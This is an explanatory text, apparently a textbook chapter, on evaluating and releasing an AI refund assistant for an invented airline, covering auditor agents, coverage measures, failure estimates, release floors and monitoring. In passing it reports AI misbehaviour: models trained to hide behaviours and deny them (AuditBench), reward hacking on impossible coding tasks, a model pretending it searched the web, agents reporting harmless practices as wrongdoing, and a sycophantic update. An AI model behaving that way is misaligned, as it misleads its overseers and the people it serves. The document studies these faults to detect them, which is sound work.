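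An open-world evaluation can also be informative when the agents fail. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the research questions from two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each. The papers' original authors then graded the results as they would a conference submission. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the graders rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. According to the logs, the agents dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and left more than half of the budget unspent. When other AI systems reviewed the work and pointed out weaknesses, the agents mostly added caveats.

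Two papers are a very small sample. The graders also knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, and stronger models have come out since, so the verdicts may already be out of date. The descriptions of what went wrong will stay useful for longer, because researchers can check newer agents for the same faults.

### AI agents that explore other models

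Developers have begun to let AI agents explore because people can read only so many logs and invent only so many attacks themselves. Anthropic released a tool for this, Petri, in October 2025. A researcher describes a situation to investigate, and an auditor agent makes a plan, plays the part of the user, simulates any tools and adapts to what the target model does. An LLM judge then scores the conversations, and people read the most worrying ones. In a pilot, Anthropic ran 111 such descriptions on 14 models. Some models, acting as agents inside fictional companies, tried to report plainly harmless practices, such as putting sugar in candy, as wrongdoing.

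Anthropic described Petri's metrics as coarse and found the tool most valuable when people also read the transcripts carefully. *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios, as well as measures to counter a model's awareness that it is being tested. Anthropic later handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that the tool would be independent of any AI company.

Testers can measure how much an exploring agent misses only if they already know the faults of the models it tests. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country, and also trained them not to confess. An investigator agent using ordinary chat identified the hidden behaviour in 35.5% of its runs, even though it could make ten guesses per run. With the best additional tool, it succeeded in 58.0%. The investigator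 ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and a stronger one might do better.

Giving this investigator summaries of Petri's conversations lowered its overall success rate slightly, to 30.9%, and changed which behaviours it found. It identified models that deferred too much to users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17, but identified models with a hidden concern for animal welfare in 37, down from 60. An airline that relied on one exploring agent would therefore tend to find the kinds of fault that agent detects best.

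The scores also depend on the material given to the auditor. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) used Petri to test coding agents for reward hacking, here meaning using unintended workarounds on tasks that were impossible to complete properly. They scored reward hacking from 1 to 10 and ran most combinations of auditor, target and context 20 times. When they gave the auditor real software as inspiration for its scenarios, the average score for one pair of auditor and target fell from 4.8 to 1.3. When they instead gave it records of the target's behaviour on a related benchmark, one pair's score rose from 1.7 to 6.1. Giving the auditor only the benchmark's abstract produced most of that increase.

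The target models were the same throughout, so these scores can't serve as stable failure rates. The invented airline could still have an agent explore 500 conversations overnight. In the morning, a tester would read the most suspicious ones and treat them as leads, like the unexpected €480 refund.

### Skill, memory and the missing failure rate

What exploratory testing finds depends heavily on who does it. In the experiment by Afzal and colleagues, practitioners who explored found a median of nine defects and students six, though this difference could be due to chance. Itkonen and Mäntylä cite a review that found that combining testers reveals more faults than combining techniques. In their own experiment, students who explored for longer found hardly any more defects (correlation 0.03). The airline would probably learn more from four people exploring for one session each than from one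 person exploring for four sessions.

Testers also misjudge how their sessions went. In the 2007 experiment, students rated written test cases as more useful for finding defects, although they had found slightly fewer with them. In 2013, students rated exploratory testing as more useful, although they had found fewer defects with it. Testers are also likely to remember one dramatic failure better than 40 routine successes. They should therefore record the tests that found nothing, and why they tried each one, during the session. Several students had trouble keeping such notes while testing, but the airline's software can at least save every message and setting automatically.

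Even with good notes, exploratory testing doesn't show how often the assistant fails in real use. Starting with the first wrong refund, the assistant got eight of the hypothetical tester's 26 conversations wrong, or 31%. But she chose 25 of them because they resembled a failure, and only about 20 of the airline's 10,000 weekly conversations do. Even if all 26 had gone well, the airline couldn't have applied the rule of three, because the tests weren't a random sample of real use.

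The airline can combine the two kinds of evidence by adding a row to its operational profile for conversations in which one of several passengers cancels and the customer writes "we". These make up 0.2% of all conversations and fail 38% of the time, so they contribute about 7.6 wrong refunds per 10,000 conversations (0.002 × 0.38). The airline knows it needs this row only because of the tester's chance observation, and it can't learn from her session how many other rows are missing.

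## Judging how much the tests have covered

The invented airline discovered its double refunds because a tester happened to write "we". To find out what else its tests have missed, the airline can measure how much they cover of a defined set, such as the lines of a program or the rules of a refund policy. Gaps in coverage are easier to interpret than high scores. If no test has touched a rule, nobody knows whether the assistant follows it, but an assistant that followed a rule in one test may still break it with the next customer.

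### Code coverage

Line coverage is the share of a program's lines that run during testing. Branch coverage is the share of its decision outcomes that occur during testing. For example, a check for missing card details has two branches, yes and no. Developers of ordinary software use both measures because tools can calculate them automatically.

Neither is very informative about an AI application, because all kinds of requests can run the same lines of the harness. The refund policy is text in the prompt, and how the assistant applies it depends on billions of numbers inside the model.

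Low code coverage is still a useful warning. In *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests*, Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2026) examined ten widely used open-source agents and traced the harness code that depends on the model's output, which reads the model's replies, checks them and decides which tool to run. On average, the developers' own tests ran only 44% of these lines and 41% of the branches. Line coverage ranged from 5% for RD-Agent to 93% for Kimi Code. The researchers then built a tool that writes tests for this code. It exposed 122 bugs, 88 of them previously unknown, and developers had confirmed 69 by the time the paper was submitted. The airline should therefore measure coverage of its harness too. A branch that handles a malformed refund amount, for example, is easy to test once someone notices that no test has run it.

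High coverage is much less informative. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) cites Inozemtseva and Holmes, who found no strong correlation between a test suite's coverage and its ability to find faults after accounting for the suite's size. In *Evaluating the effectiveness of class-level LLM-generated test suites in Python* (2026), ten language-model set-ups each used four kinds of prompt to write tests for 100 pieces of code. Coverage was close to its maximum for every combination, so it could not show which tests were better.

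### Coverage of the rules

Requirement coverage is the number of rules that have been tested. Each of the invented airline's rules needs at least two tests, one in which the assistant should act on the rule and one that tempts the assistant to break it. If a refund after a death requires a certificate, one customer supplies the certificate and should get the money, while another has none and pleads for an exception. An assistant that refused everyone would pass the second test but fail the first.

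A test covers a rule only if a situation arises in which the rule applies. For example, a run does not test the late-cancellation rule if the simulated customer gives up before mentioning the travel date. *Skill Coverage* (2026) therefore gives each rule a condition and an expected behaviour. The scorer reads the record of a run, first checks whether the condition arose, and then judges the behaviour.

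Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *PROBE*, show how much difference this makes. They built a flight-booking assistant with 20 rules, such as quoting prices only in US dollars and asking for confirmation before changing a booking. Several kinds of automated tester then tried to expose violations:

| Tester | Rules the assistant broke at least once |
|---|---|
| Scripted conversations | 1 of 20 |
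| Large model with no special training | 7 |
| Scripted conversations written with knowledge of what triggers each rule | 11 |
| Small model trained to find violations | 11 |
| Simulated customer who cooperates | 12 |

The cooperative customer exposed violations of the most rules because it completed bookings, and some rules apply only when the assistant books something. Testers who were trying to make the assistant fail rarely reached a booking, and more than 90% of the assistant's tool calls in their conversations were searches. One repeatedly asked for eight seats to test the passenger limit, but the assistant never tried to book, so the limit was not tested. The airline should therefore record how often each rule applied, as well as how often the assistant broke it.

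The number of violations is a poor measure of coverage. Under the researchers' original scoring, one trained tester produced 1,914 violations per 100 conversations but broke only 11 different rules, because it kept triggering the same few. Another produced 836 violations across 12 rules. This scoring relied partly on an LLM judge that matched human labels in only 40% of the cases checked. When the researchers rescored without the judge, the best of the trained testers dropped from 12 rules to 11.

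For an application with several agents, testers can also list what each agent may and may not do. *Testing Agentic Workflows with Structural Coverage Criteria* (2026) counts the agents that the tests reach, the tools each agent may use, the tools it must not use, and the handoffs between agents. This gives 403 items across ten applications. Kahani and Bagherzadeh report in *Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows* (2026) that 248 of these items are forbidden tools. Tests of ordinary successful tasks would rarely try to use them.

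When a model writes software from a description, testers can measure how much of the description their tests exercise. Tambon and Chenouard (2026), in *Prompt Coverage Adequacy*, reported that tests guided by this measure found over 30% more faults than tests guided by code coverage.

Requirement coverage includes only written rules. If the airline never wrote "Refund only the passengers who are cancelling", full coverage of its policy would not have revealed the double refunds. A system can also follow each rule when tested separately but fail when several apply at once, as when a customer asks for a refund after a death on a ticket bought partly with points.

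### Combinations of inputs

Testers can look for such interactions by describing each request with a few factors and combining their values. Even with only two values each, ticket type, number of passengers and the customer's mood give eight combinations. Four tests are enough to include every pair of values:

| Test | Ticket | Passengers | Customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Flexible | One | Calm |
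| 2 | Flexible | Several | Angry |
| 3 | Non-refundable | One | Angry |
| 4 | Non-refundable | Several | Calm |

Any two columns contain all four possible pairs. Testers call such a set a covering array, and *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) lists several tools that build one, including ACTS and PICT. The tester must also exclude impossible combinations, such as a group ticket for one person.

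The saving grows quickly with the number of factors. The airline might use six factors with four values each: the reason for the request, ticket type, number of passengers, payment method, time before departure and tone. That gives 4⁶ = 4,096 combinations. But the six factors form only 15 pairs, and each has 16 possible pairs of values, for a total of 240. Every test covers 15 of these, so the airline needs at least 16 tests to cover them all, and a few dozen are enough in practice.

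A set of tests that covers every pair of values can still miss faults that depend on three. The four tests in the table never try an angry customer with several passengers on a non-refundable ticket. With six factors of four values each, there are 1,280 combinations of three values, and each test covers 20. Thirty tests could therefore cover at most 600, less than half. Covering them all would take at least 64 tests, an example of the trade-off between thoroughness and cost that *TestifAI* (2026) describes. The double refunds required several passengers, only one of them cancelling, and the word "we". Even tests covering every combination of three values would have missed that fault unless someone had made the choice of pronoun a factor.

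*M³-Test* (2026) points out that the choice of factors also affects what "all pairs" guarantees. Suppose the airline varies tone and message length, with four values each. It could treat them as one factor, message style, with 16 values. Pairing every style with every ticket type then takes at least 64 tests and covers every combination of tone, length and ticket. If tone and length are separate factors, 16 tests can cover all the pairs. Both sets of tests would score 100%, but the smaller set includes only a quarter of the combinations.

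Because the system is non-deterministic, trying a combination once doesn't settle whether it works. Thirty tests contain 450 pairs, so each of the 240 pairs appears about twice on average. If a particular pair causes a failure 10% of the time, two runs have only a 19% chance of revealing it. Running each test ten times raises the chance to at least 65%. The airline should therefore report the number of runs with the coverage, for example "240 of 240 pairs, with at least ten runs each".

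Testers need not spread further runs evenly across prompts. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) looked at prompts that had the same number of failures after a few runs. The content of the prompts helped predict which would fail later, and directing extra runs at the prompts predicted to fail uncovered more hidden failures with the same amount of testing.

A covering array also includes rare requests about as often as common ones. This helps testers find faults, but the share of its tests that fail doesn't estimate the failure rate under the airline's operational profile.

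### Embeddings and combined scores

Testers can also measure how varied the requests are without choosing factors. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning, so texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Ma and colleagues suggest grouping prompts by their embeddings and checking that the tests include every group. If the airline did this with last month's conversations, it might find a group of questions about lost vouchers that no test resembled.

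But requests with similar meanings don't always call for similar decisions. If free cancellation ends 24 hours before departure, requests made 25 and 23 hours before departure have almost the same embedding but need opposite answers. A polite message and a furious one may have very different embeddings yet deserve the same refund. Ma and colleagues also propose measuring the variety of the outputs, but an assistant that invented a different fare rule for every customer would score well.

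Some testers combine several measures into one score. *AgentAssay* takes the geometric mean of five kinds of coverage, which falls to zero if any one of them is zero. A smaller gap is easier to overlook, because four kinds at 100% and a fifth at 50% still give a score of 87%. One of the five is the share of intended models that the testers have tried. An airline that uses a single model would always get 100% for that, which would raise its score without adding any information.

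### Neuron coverage

Testers who can see inside a model can measure coverage there. A language model is a neural network, made up of layers of simple units, or neurons, each of which turns the numbers it receives into an output. Neuron coverage is the share of neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold in at least one test:

coverage = (neurons that exceeded the threshold in any test) / (all neurons)

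Neuron coverage comes from DeepXplore, a 2017 system for testing neural networks, and resembles line coverage in software testing. Later versions count other things, such as neuron outputs outside the range seen in training.

Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, tested seven such measures on language models. The introduction mentions five models and four tasks, but the description of the experiments lists six of each. For one experiment, the researchers took 5,000 texts that a model had classified correctly and added slightly altered copies. Some alterations, such as changing "How" to "Htow", left the model's answer correct, while others, such as changing "medicine" to "medicwne", made it wrong.

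Copies that caused wrong answers raised neuron coverage by almost the same amount as harmless copies, so coverage is not good at detecting errors. On one of the more sensitive measures, coverage in models of the same general type as GPT-2 rose by 21.6 percentage points with harmless alterations and 22.1 with harmful ones. Overall, the harmful alterations added 0.32% more coverage than the harmless ones, or 0.28% according to another passage in the paper. Coverage evidently rises when an input is new to the model, whether or not the model gets it wrong.

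Neuron coverage is a reasonably good measure of diversity. Ren and colleagues made three sets of texts that differed in diversity and checked whether each measure ranked them correctly. The measures did so in 26 of 33 comparisons on classification tasks and 18 of 22 on text generation. They also correctly identified sets with a more even mix of categories in 30 of 33 comparisons.

Coverage also helped somewhat in generating new tests. Random alterations caused 1,589 errors in 10,000 attempts. When the software kept the altered texts that increased coverage and altered them further, it caused between 1,604 and 1,815 errors using a single coverage measure, and 2,045 using three combined. The largest increase is therefore 4.56 percentage points, as the abstract reports, although the introduction gives 3.35%.

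The models date from 2018 to 2023, and the largest has seven billion parameters, so the results may not hold for current models. *RACC* (2026) describes the older measures as impractical for large language models because they require too much computation, and proposes a measure based on the model's internal representations. The invented airline couldn't use any of these measures because it rents its model and can't see the neurons.

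### Estimating how many kinds of failure remain

The measures described so far require a list of rules, factors or neurons, but no one has a complete list of the ways an assistant can fail. *Who Tests the Testers?* (2026) examined what safety benchmarks for agents leave out. It suggests that generating more tests covers more unsafe behaviour, but describes complete coverage as unattainable. Testers can still use a method from ecology to estimate how much they are missing.

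If an ecologist catches 500 insects in a rainforest and many of the species in her sample appear only once, there are probably many more species to find. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies this reasoning to software testing. Each test is like a caught insect, and the species are whatever the tester wants to discover, such as types of failure.

Suppose an early version of the invented assistant fails in 500 of 10,000 simulated conversations, drawn at random from the operational profile. Engineers sort the failures into 30 types, of which 12 appear only once. The Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 from an idea of Alan Turing's, puts the chance that the next failure will be of a new type at

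f₁ / n = 12 / 500 = 2.4%

where f₁ is the number of types seen exactly once and n is the number of failures. To see why, set aside each of the 500 failures in turn and ask whether its type appears among the other 499. It doesn't in exactly 12 cases. The failure set aside is, in effect, the next one to arrive, so 12 in 500 is a natural estimate of how often a new arrival will be of an unfamiliar type.

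Dividing by all the conversations instead gives 12/10,000, or 0.12%. The airline can therefore expect about 12 of its next 10,000 conversations to fail in ways that its engineers haven't seen.

Testers can use this estimate to decide when to stop. The airline could continue until the estimate falls below one new type of failure in 10,000 conversations. After 40,000 conversations, it would meet that target if fewer than four types had appeared only once. Böhme also describes ways to predict how much more testing is needed to reach a target. He checked the ecological methods by running a fuzzer, a program that generates test inputs automatically, on six open-source programs for a total of 8.2 months. The estimates were reasonably accurate and improved with more inputs.

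The method can be useful even when testing has found no errors. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) explains that the estimate is then an upper limit on the chance that the next input exposes an error, because an error would itself be something new. This holds only if the tester counts kinds of behaviour, such as sequences of tool calls, and a failure looks different from earlier behaviour. A refund of the wrong amount may not look different, because it can follow the same sequence of tool calls as a correct one.

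Testers can also apply the estimate to a model's answers to a single question. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) groups the answers by meaning and uses 1 − f₁/n to estimate how much of the model's range the sample has captured. If the airline repeats a conversation 20 times and two kinds of reply appear only once, the next run has roughly a 10% chance of producing a new kind, which would be a good reason to keep testing.

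### How far to trust the estimate

The estimate can be imprecise. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a guarantee on its error that holds for any mix of types. With 500 failures, the true value lies within about 23 percentage points of the estimate in at least 95% of samples, and narrowing the margin to two points would take about 64,000 failures. Typical errors are smaller than this worst-case bound, but *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) warns that the estimate varies greatly from sample to sample.

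The total number of types is even harder to estimate. A simple adjustment in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size* multiplies the 30 known types by n/(n − f₁), which gives 30.7, or about one missed type. A formula by the statistician Anne Chao instead adds f₁²/(2f₂) to the known types, where f₂ is the number of types seen exactly twice. If there are four of those, the estimate is 48. The missing types may be numerous but very rare, so the airline would do better to rely on the chance of meeting a new type than on an estimate of the total.

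The result also depends on how engineers group the failures. According to *The Architecture of Errors* (2026), one published scheme sorts about 300,000 failures in mathematics problems into 15 to 20 categories. If the airline used five broad categories, each would probably appear many times, and the estimated chance of a new type would be zero. If it treated every route and fare as a separate type, hundreds might appear only once, which would raise the estimate. The airline should therefore decide how to group failures before counting them.

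The calculation also assumes that every failure comes from the same random process. Testers who hunt for faults break this assumption, and the error can go in either direction:

| What the testers do (invented figures) | Failures | Types seen once | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample conversations at random | 500 | 12 | 2.4% |
| Add 100 variations on a known fault | 600 | 12 | 2.0% |
| Reproduce each of the 12 one-off failures | 512 | 0 | 0% |
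| Look for oddities, and find ten new types in 20 failures | 520 | 22 | 4.2% |

Reproducing the one-off failures is sensible engineering, but it reduces the estimate to zero even though the testers have learned nothing about the types they haven't found. Hunting for oddities raises the estimate, even though the testers now know ten more types and fewer remain. Böhme's fuzzer also favoured promising inputs, and his estimates were still accurate, but his evidence comes from months of automated testing and may not apply to a person following a hunch for an afternoon. The airline should keep its exploratory findings out of the calculation.

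Changes in traffic or in the assistant's model can also introduce failures that could not have appeared in the old sample, so testers then have to restart the count.

*Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing* (2025) argues that stopping rules depend on estimators whose reliability needs checking, and proposes testing those estimators on artificial programs for which the right answer is known. The airline can run a simpler check by splitting its 10,000 conversations at random, using one half to predict how many new types the other will contain, and then counting them.

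### Seeding faults to test the tests

Testers can also check a test suite with mutation testing. They make many copies of the software, each seeded with one small fault, and count how many of the faults the tests detect. *Who Verifies the Builder?* considers this a stronger check than code coverage, because detecting seeded faults is associated with detecting real ones.

In the ten harnesses studied by Xiong and colleagues, the developers' tests detected on average only 34% of the faults seeded in code that depends on the model's output. Kimi Code's tests ran 93% of the lines in that code but detected 71% of the faults, so some faulty code ran without causing any test to fail.

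Kahani and Bagherzadeh seeded faults in the connections between agents. One of their ten applications is a customer-service system in which a first agent passes each request to another that answers common questions or to a third that changes seats. The researchers removed handoffs, broke tools, deleted instructions and let agents use forbidden tools, producing 1,084 faulty versions in all. They then compared four sets of tests:

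| Tests | Faults noticed from changes in tool use or handoffs | Faults noticed from a forbidden tool call |
|---|---|---|
| Quick checks of the agents nearest the start | 72% | 56% |
| Random tenth of the full set | 49% | 40% |
| Tests of whether each agent can do its job | 56% | 50% |
| Full set, including attempts to use every forbidden tool | 100% | 100% |

The full set scores 100% by design, because the researchers counted only faults that it could detect. The three smaller sets are simple imitations of common practice, so real test suites may do better or worse. Even so, tests that check only whether an agent completes its task are likely to miss a lost restriction. For example, the question-answering agent still answers questions after it gains the ability to change seats, and it may seldom change them unless a test includes a request to do so.

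Tests were least likely to detect faults that removed a restriction without granting permission. The three smaller sets detected only 19 to 28% of these faults. But the tool still couldn't be used in this experiment, so the low figure is less worrying than it looks.

Because outputs vary, a test can also appear to detect a fault that isn't there. Kahani and Bagherzadeh ran each test three times and counted a fault if at least two runs differed from the original's usual behaviour. If an unaltered assistant behaves unusually in 10% of runs, a test has a 2.8% chance of meeting that condition by luck. In a suite of 100 such tests, the chance of at least one false detection is 94%. The researchers limited the problem by running only the tests connected to each change. The airline should also run its suite on an unaltered copy and count how many faults it detects.

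The invented airline could seed faults by loading last year's refund policy, deleting the instruction to ask for a certificate, or making the booking tool leave out the second passenger. It could also bring back the version that issued double refunds, since real faults are more convincing than made-up ones. If the suite misses a seeded fault, the engineers know which test to add.

Testers can use the results to estimate the number of real faults only if those faults are as easy to detect as the seeded ones. In that case, if the suite detects 15 of 20 seeded faults and has found nine real ones, the same detection rate would imply 12 real faults in total, with three still hidden. But engineers tend to seed faults they can imagine, and they have probably already written tests for those, so the seeded faults may be easier to detect.

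### Designing a system that needs fewer tests

The airline can also reduce the number of behaviours it has to test. Wampler's *How Can We Test Enterprise AI Applications?* describes a healthcare chatbot that patients can ask for a repeat prescription. Patients phrase the request in many ways, but even a small language model can recognise them, and the chatbot then gives a fixed response. The model only has to classify the message, so testers can compare its choice with a stored answer.

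The invented airline could do the same with refunds. The model would read the customer's message and fill in the reason, the ticket type and the time before departure, and ordinary code would calculate the refund. With four values for each, there are only 64 combinations, so conventional tests can check them all. Tone and wording could no longer affect the calculation, although they could still lead the model to fill in the wrong reason. The airline could also show customers the passengers on the booking and ask them to tick those who are cancelling, so that the assistant wouldn't have to work out whom "we" refers to.

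Fixed handling helps least where the assistant is already reliable. In the airline's profile, cancelled flights and flexible tickets make up 70% of conversations but account for only 2.8 of the 10.7 wrong decisions expected each week, so even perfect code for these requests would prevent at most 2.8. If the model misclassified one in 1,000 of the other 3,000 conversations as a routine cancellation, it could add three wrong decisions a week and cancel out the gain. The airline therefore has to test the classification as carefully as it tested the refunds, and could ask customers to confirm what they want before it pays.

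Passing the hardest requests to staff would help more. Requests about death or serious illness account for four of the expected wrong decisions each week but only 100 conversations. If the assistant recognised 90% of them and handed them over, it would make about 3.6 fewer wrong decisions a week, bringing its total down to about seven, below the limit of ten. These requests would also be simpler to test, because the assistant would only have to recognise a bereaved or seriously ill customer, not decide what the airline owes.

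## Deciding on release and checking the results in production

Once the invented airline has its test results, someone has to decide whether the assistant may pay refunds. Even good tests can miss faults that appear only in use, so the airline also needs a plan for finding them after release.

### Floors instead of one score

A single overall score makes the decision look easy, but a good result on one measure can hide a bad result on another. Suppose the airline averages three measures for two versions of its assistant:

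| Measure (invented results) | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct refund decisions | 99.9% | 99.0% |
| Clear refusals | 95% | 99% |
| Friendly tone | 96% | 99% |
| Average | 97.0% | 99.0% |

Version B has the better average, but it would make 100 wrong refund decisions a week, and version A only ten.

The airline can avoid this by setting a floor, or minimum acceptable result, for each important measure and refusing to release a version that misses any floor. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, propose this for banks and similar firms. Their September draft describes a document, called a profile, that accompanies each agent in use. The profile specifies the level of autonomy, setting, kinds of action and controls for which the agent is claimed to work reliably. Missing a safety floor blocks the profile, however good the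 agent's average result. The firm must set its floors before testing begins, so that it can't choose ones its agent has already cleared.

One of the draft's examples is an agent that investigates alerts about suspicious bank transactions. It must not invent facts in its reports or attempt to close a case. The rule covers attempts because a control may block the action itself. If the airline's assistant tries to pay a stranger's card and the payment code stops it, the airline loses no money but learns that it depends entirely on that code to prevent such payments.

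The draft gives no numerical thresholds and lists the number of repeated runs as an open question. This is a large gap, because a requirement of zero failures means little unless the number of tests is specified. By the rule of three, zero failures in n independent tests gives a 95% upper bound on the failure rate of about 3/n.

### Higher requirements for more autonomy

Hsu and colleagues define five tiers of autonomy, adapted partly from the levels used for self-driving cars:

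| Tier | What the agent may do | The invented assistant at this tier |
|---|---|---|
| T0 | Suggest, but not act | Drafts a reply for an employee to send |
| T1 | Take single actions when a person asks | Looks up a booking on request |
| T2 | Carry out a task, with a person approving every important action | Works out the refund, and an employee approves the payment |
| T3 | Carry out the whole task and ask for help when unsure | Pays routine refunds and passes doubtful ones to staff |
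| T4 | Act without approval, within limits that software enforces | Pays any refund up to a fixed amount |

They also rank twelve kinds of action, largely by how hard each is to undo. Reading a record ranks lowest, and moving money is among the irreversible actions. The airline therefore has two reasons to be strict about an assistant that pays refunds by itself.

Human approval allows a lower floor if employees reliably catch errors. If they catch 80% of wrong refunds, the assistant can make five wrong decisions in 1,000 conversations and the airline will still meet its limit of one. But an employee who sees 199 correct proposals for every wrong one may start approving them without reading. If employees catch only 20%, four of the five wrong decisions will get through.

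For this reason, Hsu and colleagues classify an agent as T2 only if the approval records show that people take time over their decisions and sometimes edit or reject a proposal. Otherwise, they classify it as T3, whatever the firm's rules say. They also suggest adding harmless wrong proposals to the queue, and blocking them before they take effect, to see how many the reviewers catch. If the airline added 50 and its employees caught 40, the catch rate would be 80%, with a Wilson interval of 67% to 89%. At 67%, more than 1.6 wrong decisions per 1,000 would get through, so the airline would need a larger test.

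Because a firm may be tempted to understate its agent's risk, the draft labels each profile by its evidence: the firm's own documents, the firm's own tests, or tests by an independent assessor. When parts of a claim have different levels of evidence, the lowest level applies to the whole claim.

### Floors for the invented airline

The airline plans to run its assistant at T3 and might set these floors:

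| Measure | Floor | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong refund decisions | At most one in 1,000 conversations | No more than 12 failures in 19,400 independent tests |
| Refunds to a card that didn't pay for the booking | None | The payment code rejects every such request in conventional tests |
| Another passenger's details revealed | None | 3,000 adversarial conversations without a failure |
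| Requests about death or serious illness passed to staff | At least 90% | The lower end of the 95% interval is above 90% |
| Refusals that state the correct fare rule | At least 95% | Specialists' labels on a random sample |

Tone has no floor, because the airline wouldn't delay a release over it.

Adding floors also makes a good assistant more likely to fail by bad luck. If it has a 10% chance of missing each of five floors, and the results are independent, it has a 41% chance of missing at least one (1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41). The airline should therefore keep the list of floors short and run enough tests to make such failures rare.

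### Running unseen beside the old system

After the offline tests, the airline can run the assistant in shadow mode. The assistant receives real requests, but customers never see its replies and a stand-in for the payment tool records its refunds without paying them. Employees handle the same requests as usual.

The airline then compares the assistant's decisions with the employees'. If employees make two wrong decisions per 1,000 conversations, the assistant makes one, and their mistakes never overlap, they will disagree about 30 times in a week of 10,000 conversations. Specialists can check those 30 in a day or two, but they won't find mistakes that the employees and the assistant share.

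Shadow mode also can't show how customers would respond to the assistant. If the assistant asks for a booking reference but the employee asks for a name, the customer answers the employee, and the rest of the conversation no longer fits what the assistant wrote.

OpenAI uses a similar method on stored conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user's message, and had a new model write the next reply. An LLM judge then counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the researchers compared these forecasts with what happened after release. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

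Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the real rate. When a kind of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common, the method predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. On the kinds that OpenAI's older test of difficult prompts also covered, it was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the older test. But for GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming each rate would match the previous model's, partly because many rates hardly changed.

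The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2. They attribute most of the large errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one. They estimate that with a perfect simulation, no forecast for GPT-5.4 would have been off by more than a factor of about 2.5. The airline could have the same problem, because its stand-in payment tool may never time out, although the real one does.

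### Releasing to some customers first

The next stage is a canary release, in which a small share of customers get the new version. This limits the damage from a serious fault. If the assistant were wrong in one conversation in 100, releasing it to 5% of customers would cause about five wrong decisions a week instead of 100.

A small release is also slow to reveal smaller faults. Assuming the airline recognises every wrong decision it checks, the stages compare as follows:

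| Stage | Conversations checked a week | Wrong decisions expected at the limit | Time to check 3,000 conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode, all requests | 10,000 | 10 | 2 days |
| Release to 5% of customers | 500 | 0.5 | 6 weeks |
| Release to half of customers | 5,000 | 5 | 4 days |
| Review of a random sample after full release | 200 | 0.2 | 15 weeks |

A first week at 5% without a wrong decision is therefore good evidence only against gross faults.

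In an A/B test, the airline would randomly assign customers to the old or new version, so that a storm or public holiday would affect both groups alike. But with half of the customers in each group, it would need nearly five weeks to reliably detect a doubling in the rate of wrong refunds. It could detect a change in satisfaction sooner, because every customer can give a rating. However, satisfaction ratings can miss wrong refunds, since a customer who receives €100 too much will probably be pleased. OpenAI's A/B test of the sycophantic GPT-4o update had a similar weakness.

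Reviewers can find more faults by checking a random sample plus conversations that look suspicious, such as those where the customer came back the next day. They have to leave these added conversations out of the failure rate, as they do with exploratory findings.

### Drift alarms and rollback

A drift alarm warns the airline when a measure moves outside its normal range. Suppose the airline finds every wrong refund in its accounts, normally about ten a week, and sets the alarm to go off at 18. Chance alone would trigger it about once in 70 weeks. If the true rate doubled, it would go off in about 70% of weeks, so the airline would usually know within a week or two.

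If the airline relied on complaints and learned of only one wrong refund in five, it would see about two in a normal week. An alarm set at six would have a similar rate of false alarms, but if wrong refunds doubled, it would take almost five weeks on average to go off. Customers who were paid too much seldom complain, so the airline should check its accounts.

An alarm can also rerun fixed questions. *We measured Opus 5.5 for 30 days. Here's what we found* (NinjaHawk, 2026) describes an open-source project in which a developer screened 2,336 questions on Claude Opus 5.5. The model got about 97% of them either always right or always wrong. The developer kept 78 that it sometimes missed and ran them every day. Accuracy was 58.4% in the first ten days, 59.2% in the next ten and 57.1% in the ten after that.

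The standard error of each change was 1.8 points, so neither was significant. At the usual significance and power, the test would reliably detect only drops of about five points or more, and would need ten days of answers to do so. But the questions were chosen to be close to the model's limits, so a five-point drop on them might correspond to a much smaller drop on ordinary questions.

An alarm doesn't show what caused it. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a typical kind of misbehaviour varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next, although updates to the system prompt complicate the comparison. If the failure rate rises the week after a release, the invented airline should check whether its customers' requests have changed too.

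If the release is at fault, the airline can roll back to the previous version. It has to keep that version working, which may be impossible if the provider has withdrawn the model. It should also check that the old prompt contains the current refund policy. A rollback stops further mistakes but doesn't recover money already paid to the wrong people.

### The Claude Code regressions of 2026

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, began complaining in early March 2026 that it had become worse. In April, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes in the harness:

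| Change | In effect | Models affected | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Less thinking before answers |
| Faulty clearing of old reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tool |
| Instruction to write less | 16 to 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | Worse code |

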